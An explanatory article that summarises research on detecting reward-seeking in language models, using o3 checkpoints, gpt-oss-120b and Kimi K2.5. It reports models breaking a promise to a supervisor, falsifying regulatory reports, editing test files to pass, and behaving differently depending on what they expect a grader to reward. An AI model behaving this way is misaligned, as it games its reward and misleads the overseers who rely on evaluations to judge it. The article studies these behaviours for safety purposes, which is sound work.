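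The method needed two opposing parties. In an earlier version, the documents gave only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader. Because of this result, a change in the gap is easier to interpret than its absolute size.

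They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training progressed. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents.

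Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
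|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task. For the late checkpoint, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

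The late checkpoint's rate was already close to that 87% before it learned from any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make the model much less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, cutting the rate to 9%.

This is a problem for evaluation even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. Every broken promise in this experiment is easy to identify, so the 9% can be an accurate measurement of the copy that learned that honesty earns reward, but it would still poorly predict what the model does when it expects a different grader. Using an outside evaluator, or even a human rater, can correct scoring errors, but it can't by itself make the outputs typical of what the model produces when nobody is grading.

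Training that rewards cheating appears to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit test files during training on coding tasks. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than that behaviour.

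The o3 evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released model. The researchers also didn't compare the original and retrained checkpoints across a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they can't rule out that the document training had unintended effects. But the comparisons between checkpoints and between opposing parties make the o3 evidence much stronger evidence about the effect of training than the GPT-4o account, which has neither.
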